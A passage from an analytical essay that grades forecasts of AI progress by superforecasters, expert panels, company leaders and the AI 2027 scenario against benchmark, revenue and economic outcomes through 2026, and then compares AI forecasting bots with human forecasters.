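| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters were much too optimistic on the climate questions, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

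Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend. That is partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that careful judgement adds much to a trend line over two or three years.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

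In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

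| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours (most panellists); 6 hours (Todd) | about 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
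| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts were less accurate than his. He had expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030.

Cautious forecasts of AI time horizons can quickly go out of date. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on April 20, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

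The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts had not yet been beaten, but more than seven months remained. They implied a doubling time of seven months, which is the long-run trend since 2019, because going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months. A four-month doubling time, roughly the pace since 2023, would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast.

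The same panel was even more cautious about later years. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts were in effect predicting that each doubling would soon take more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which is nearer to the old trend.

### A group that got the benchmarks right

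The best evidence against Todd's conclusion comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It opened in late 2024 and collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
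| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd made a less accurate forecast of 32% for the end of 2026.

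The respondents were unusual, though. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Some also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose reported FrontierMath score of 24% was far above the previous best of 2%. These later respondents forecast FrontierMath accurately, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024.

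Even this group was off by a factor of almost two on revenue. Part of the error came from the starting value, which was based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the true total would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the experts on LEAP have. The leaders' forecasts are harder to score, because they usually make them in speeches and posts that don't define what would count as success.

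At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports. The forecast has a year left, but it hasn't come true yet, since the best model still does worse than a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

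In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did not specify whose code, but the most natural reading is code across the whole software industry. On that reading the forecast was wrong, because AI was writing far less than 90% of the industry's code by September 2025.

Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was "increasingly likely" to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. It did not, although he hadn't said it was certain to. Sam Altman was more careful, writing in *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents caught on in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September. But agents for everyday tasks such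 as booking travel struggled to find users.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymously run site AI Forecast Ledger, marks Altman's forecast, the ones about code, and Musk's end-of-2025 date as missed. The site has AI models check its verdicts. Only five of its twelve forecasts had come due by August 2026, and it deliberately collects the loudest ones, so its low success rate is weak evidence of how well leaders forecast in general. Its verdicts also need checking against the original words. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The site counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows the advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than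 a radiologist.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever a company leader expects in six months will take six to eighteen months. That seems fair for the forecasts about coding, but it is much too generous an estimate for the broadest forecasts, which nobody can yet say are only a year late. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

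### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it includes dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by calculating how fast each quantity has moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, put the overall pace at about 65%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised it to between 70% and 90%.

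If progress runs at 90% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in April 2027, 24 months after its publication, would happen around the end of June 2027. At 70%, the event would happen in February 2028. Either delay would be a small error for such an aggressive forecast.

The result depends on how the group averages the predictions and which ones it counts. Seven of the fifteen predictions in the February grading concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. This gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. In one of the dropped benchmark predictions, the scenario had the SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping a slow result like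 that raises the average, so part of the improvement since February may come from the change in which predictions the group counted.

Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI was speeding up research less than the scenario estimated, which the group now thinks is mainly because it overestimated the speedup at the start. The scenario was further off on China. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened as far as Lifland and colleagues know. The scenario's largest error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest's respondents also did.

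Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for success, but their medians, the dates by which they thought success was more likely than not, were later. A scenario built around that earlier year should usually run ahead of reality.

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd's own list contains only five formal forecasts. For three of them, the outcome fell or seemed likely to fall within his stated range. His forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. Both benchmarks test reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is the kind of work that reinforcement learning improved most. Because the two misses share this cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

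The same problem affects the 2022 tournament. If its four AI questions had been independent, superforecasters' forecasts would imply a combined chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. Experts' forecasts would imply about 1 in 500, which makes the experts look 65 times better. But a single advance in language models could easily raise all four results together. If they always rose or fell as a group, the combined chance could be as high as the lowest single figure, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts would then look less than four times better. Both groups were clearly too pessimistic about AI progress, but there is far too little data to say by how much.

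The choice of questions may also affect how accurate forecasts appear. People mostly write forecasting questions about benchmarks that researchers are currently trying to beat, and developers tune their models for well-known tests. The AI Digest chose about half its survey questions to track AI's ability to do AI research, because the survey was meant to test a view of the future much like the one in *AI 2027*. Questions about robots or about hospitals adopting AI might have produced a different score.

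An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found this kind of split. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

Question wording can distort the results of a good panel too. One early LEAP question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities, including a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could have given nearly the same answer if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected, in posts including *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert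 AI Panel"* (2025).

Experts disagree a lot about future AI progress. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

Better benchmark scores don't always mean more useful AI, and time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than on METR's tests. If forecasters had underestimated only benchmark scores, their mistake might not matter much. But revenue also beat their forecasts by a wide margin in 2025 and was ahead of them again in 2026. This is the main reason to think the mistake matters, because customers don't pay for a high score on FrontierMath.

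However, the 2026 comparison depends on how partner sales are counted. A widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and Axios reported in October that the figure was $20 billion lower without that adjustment. If partner sales make up the same share of Anthropic's revenue, its $65 billion would shrink to about $46 billion, and the two companies' combined annualized revenue in the autumn would have been about $96 billion. The superforecasters' $90 billion would still be too low, but by much less, and revenue would have passed it months later than July. Todd may have been too optimistic in predicting $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026.

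Most cautious forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. This was a fairly easy test, since predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe. The longer-term forecasts can't be judged yet. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues that included 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. In a scenario of moderate AI progress to 2030, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

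So for most of the groups surveyed, Todd is right about benchmarks and, less certainly, about revenue. The claim doesn't extend to AI's effects on the economy or on public opinion.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many forecasters expected a return to the older trend. Todd often forecast a rate between the two, and he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. The LEAP forecasts for time horizons fit this explanation well, but they also show that forecasters still leaned toward the older trend in the spring of 2026, after two years of faster progress.

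Assuming a rate of progress halfway between the old and new trends can't explain the largest errors, though. Epoch's capabilities index rose 8 points a year under the old trend and 15 under the new one. Someone who assumed 11.5 points a year from March 2025 would have been about 6 points too low by the end of 2026, which is only five months of progress. But progress on FrontierMath was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast.

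He gives two more reasons for that. The first is that he neglected log-odds early on. This explains some of his errors, but even in log-odds, FrontierMath scores rose about four times as fast in 2026 as his forecasts for 2026 and 2030 implied. The second is that he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The second mistake seems to have been more important, and extending a trend line would not have corrected it, because there was no series of solved Millennium problems before 2026.

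### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they are about as good as skilled people at predicting events over a few months. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest on world events, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Typical questions were whether an American state would restrict data centres and how much a barrel of oil would cost. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

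The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters, so Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts their lead in early 2026 at 1.25 points, too small to be statistically significant, and by the summer it had fallen to 0.26.

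A third comparison, between AI models and superforecasters, is more disputed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on a benchmark created by its publisher, the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and has a stake in the answer, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known results are mostly short-range ones that a database can settle. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that an AI can score well by copying betting market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying is sensible in a contest, but it wouldn't help predict what AI will be able to do in 2035 because there is no reliable market price for that.

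Even among human forecasters, skill at short-range forecasting has not been much of a guide to accuracy about AI so far. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about world events, but in the 2022 tournament they gave the AI results that occurred less than half the probability that experts did. Short-range accuracy about AI doesn't settle the dispute over long-range forecasts either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later.

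Scott Alexander gives a reason for more optimism about AI forecasters in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Much of the uncertainty in a football match is luck, which no amount of intelligence can remove. But whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may depend far more on facts about technology and economics that a good enough forecaster could work out. Even if so, it would be hard to know which forecaster had worked them out. A bot in FutureEval's spring round could learn from 297 scored questions in a few months, while a forecast for 2050 gives no feedback until then.

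On other topics, developers test forecasting bots on past events so they don't have to wait for outcomes. They give a bot only the news available on some earlier date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. For AI progress over several years, this works only if the underlying model's training data doesn't reveal the outcome. A model trained only on data through 2020 would allow a fair test, but it would be about as capable as GPT-3.
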